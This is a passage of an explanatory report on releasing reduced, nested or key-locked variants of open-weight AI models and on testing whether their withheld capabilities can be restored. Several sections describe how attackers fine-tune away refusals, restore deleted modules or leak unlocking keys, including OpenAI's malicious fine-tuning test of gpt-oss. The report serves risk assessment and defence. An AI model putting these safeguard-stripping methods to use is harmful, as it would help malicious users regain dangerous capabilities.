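A trusted user can give the key away, which makes an attack on the weights unnecessary. Everyone in a tier has the same key, so one person can unlock the tier for anyone who has downloaded the model. That person can also make the swaps and share the rearranged model, which runs without a key. In the three-tier design, a user at the top holds all three keys and can leak every tier at once.

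The developer can't undo such a leak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that open-weight models "spread irreversibly", and a new key would protect only later releases. It would also require new pretraining, unless the developer had included a spare key from the start.

Separate keys for each user would help trace a leak, but the design can support only a few. Each key must be included in pretraining and, in the three-tier version, needs its own 5% of the parameters. Even if every parameter were swappable, that would allow only 20 keys.

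Any tier that users run on their own machines can leak in this way, including one the developer distributes as an adapter. The developer could prevent this by running the keyed model on its own servers and never handing out the key, but then it would have little reason to include the private capability in the published weights.

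## What does this mean for releasing reduced variants of open-weight models?

Developers can publish a reduced model in four ways, but only two of them, releasing a slice alone and deleting restricted modules, withhold any parameters from the recipient.

| Form of release | What the recipient holds | What recovery takes | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights with a low setting | Every parameter | Changing the setting, with no data or training | Needs no test, since the highest setting is the full model |
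| Slice alone | The inner network, which has usually trained on every subject | A large share of the original pretraining for general ability, but possibly very little for one subject | No direct test, only estimates from pruning and enlarging other models |
| Core with restricted modules deleted | A core that is about as weak in those subjects as a model trained without them | Text on the subject. Half a million tokens restored about a fifth of the loss, and 40 million restored nearly all of it in a similar model | Up to 5 billion parameters, with small fine-tuning budgets and no practical tasks |
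| Full weights with a secret key | Every parameter, but not the key | The key from one trusted user, or training on similar material | One fine-tuning attack, on invented facts in a 180-million-parameter model |

Deleting modules is the best-supported way to restrict the subjects a model can handle. A developer could also delete the modules and then publish only a slice of the remaining core, which would limit both the subjects and the difficulty of the problems the model can handle. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

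### Why publishing a restriction differs from hosting it

A provider can tighten a hosted tier as soon as it finds a weakness, but a published tier has to resist any attack invented after its release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

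Someone who holds the weights can also make as many attempts as their budget allows, with nobody watching. If only one in twenty ways of fine-tuning a model breaks its restriction, someone who tries 60 unrelated ways has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this risk is realistic. The researchers tested four methods meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, changing either the data, the fine-tuning method or the starting weights in each attack. In many cases, the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Their main experiments used image models, with some further results on language models.

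Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without removing the safeguards themselves. They expect the most serious misuse to be limited to well-resourced groups, because the largest open models are expensive to run and fine-tune. Reduced variants lose some of that protection because they are cheaper to run and retrain.

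People can also combine releases from a nested family. All the variants from one GRAM training run have the same core, so anyone who obtains a deleted module can put it back. In the 800-million-parameter model, a module has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. If a developer published the core and gave the virology module to vetted laboratories, anyone who obtained a leaked copy of the module could add it to the public model. Two groups with different modules could also exchange them. Similarly, if a developer publishes a slice this year and a larger tier next year, the second release supplies what the first withheld.

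A leak of a separately trained larger model would do as much harm. Nesting only makes the withheld part smaller and lets people add it to the copies they already have. Before each release, a developer therefore has to consider what else it has published or plans to publish from the same family.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers objected to other developers reporting how often a released model refuses unsafe requests, because an attacker can train the refusals away. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but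 without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and largely preserved its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to solve specialist problems, such as finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

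Training the model on 264 hacking challenges made little difference to its computer security skills. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own services. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either. The results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

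This attacker was far better funded than those in most academic recovery tests, but the study did not test the attack that matters most for a reduced variant. Someone who wanted to restore a deleted module would train the model on the material that had been withheld. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on it afterwards. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores.

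OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but this seems to have had little effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. OpenAI had trained both models to comply with requests before testing them. Reducing the amount of text on a subject may therefore not limit a model's ability in it.

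In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### What a recovery test should include

Proud and Fram, who ran the Reflection tests, write the requirement for a restricted model θ as

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ,

where a is an attack within a given budget and f is a question format. The function "cast" rounds the attacked weights to the numerical precision in which people will run the model. M_f is the resulting score on the restricted subject, and τ is the highest score the developer will accept. Because the maximum covers every attack and every format, the worst result decides. A separate condition limits the damage to other abilities.

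Suppose that τ is 40% and a developer gets these results.

| Fine-tuning budget | Score when asked directly | Score when choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| 1 million tokens | 31% | 45% |
| 300 million tokens | 34% | 62% |

The average is 38%, but the model fails because of the 45% and 62% results. A developer who asked only direct questions, or skipped the fine-tuning, would have released it.

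The budgets should cover as much training as a serious attacker could run, including long training on text about the restricted subject. For a slice, they should also cover adding parameters. The tester should try several learning rates and kinds of data at each budget, since Li and colleagues' results show how misleading a single setup can be. Before fine-tuning, the tester should also rescale the weights to make the model as easy to train as possible.

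An attack should count as successful only if the model remains useful afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, so testers have to measure both.

Fine-tuning a control model that never learned the subject shows whether a better way of removing it would help. If the control also reaches 62% after 300 million tokens, the subject is easy to teach, and the release fails the test whatever removal method is used. If the control reaches only 35%, a release made with a better method might pass.

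Testing a slice requires a second control, an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. If the slice reached the full model's performance sooner than this control did, nesting would have made recovery easier.

Each control requires another pretraining run. Developers adopt nesting partly to avoid such runs, so they may have to train the controls only at small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Extrapolating is risky because the small GRAM models recovered much more than the large ones when given the same half a million tokens.

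### When similar models are already available

A test should also compare the model with others that people can already download, to measure the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Suppose a slice scores 50% on a dangerous subject, the full model scores 60%, and another developer has already published a model that scores 58%. Withholding the full model then denies an attacker at most two percentage points.

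OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to that.

Withholding a tier offers protection only until other open models match it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A developer that withholds its strongest tier might therefore gain about that much time, or less if its full model is already behind the best closed ones.

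A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that restricting its strongest model gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely and through an API, and finally as open weights. A developer could publish a slice before releasing the full model. The delay would probably help more with software flaws, which defenders can patch in weeks, than with biological threats, for which vaccines and other defenses take much longer.

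If developers consider only marginal risk, they can justify a long series of releases that together do serious harm. If each new open model scores two points above the best existing one, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Developers also face a coordination problem. If each cites its rivals' models as a reason to publish, none will withhold anything, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

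### How developers grade access today

The largest current access programs are for cybersecurity, and they give users query access only. In OpenAI's program, people who verify their identity can use its models for security work with fewer refusals. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the program, predicted that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

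In August 2026, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without some of its usual filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that has further training in security work and refuses less. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of an internal set of advanced security requests, compared with 2.0% for Sol under Daybreak Blue and 1.5% for Sol with its usual filters.

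Those figures measure the models' compliance more than their ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and was not meant to be much more capable. Much of what the top tier offers is therefore already in the general model's weights, which is acceptable only because OpenAI has not released them.

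Anthropic began more restrictively. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched in April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three new tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organizations and covers work such as analyzing malware.
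- Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organization develop attacks and test systems with the owner's permission.
- Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications in collaboration with the US government.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the tiers adjust the safeguards on the same models. Anthropic also switches models for some requests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it sent certain high-risk security and biology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This serves the same purpose as lowering a nested model's rank for one request, but uses a separate, existing model.

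*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for tools such as protein-design models that distinguish between access to a model's weights and access to query it. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
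|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A developer that hosts a tool at level 2 or above can apply the rules for the level below. Under this scheme, a developer could publish a reduced variant openly only if the variant's own risk were very low. The developer would have to judge that risk by what people could turn the variant into with further training, since Carter and Butchello include fine-tuning among the things that someone who has the full model can do without oversight.

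They also give the example of EvolutionaryScale, which offers its biological model ESM3 through an API and publishes a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. They do not describe the smaller model as nested in the larger one. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention nested networks when they describe their tiers either.

### Openness, misuse and unequal access

Open weights have large benefits, and a reduced release keeps many of them. Tse and colleagues write that open weights allow research that requires access to a model's internals, use where data must stay on site, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. A hospital that wants to summarize medical records on its own computers loses little if the model lacks a virology module.

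Releasing a reduced model disadvantages people who need the restricted subject and can't use a hosted model. For example, a security team may not be allowed to send a client's code to another company. If the published model lacks its cybersecurity module, the team has to use another open model, perhaps one with no restrictions. Outside researchers also can't examine the parts the developer withheld, so they have to trust the developer's account of how dangerous those parts are.

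By contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The paper also cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering the subject out of the training data reduced this risk.

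Any restricted tier gives someone the power to decide who gets access. Axios reported in June 2026 that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers identity checks and objective criteria, which it plans to automate over time. That makes the decisions more consistent, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria.

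Criteria that look neutral can favor established institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks are often biased against newer and poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South. For example, an established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier.

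Publishing the weights doesn't make access equal, because running a large model takes expensive hardware and technical skill. Carter and Butchello argue that an API can reach more people, especially if it is free or cheap. A developer could publish the reduced model and host the restricted tier for vetted users. People who work offline or with confidential data would still have only the reduced model.
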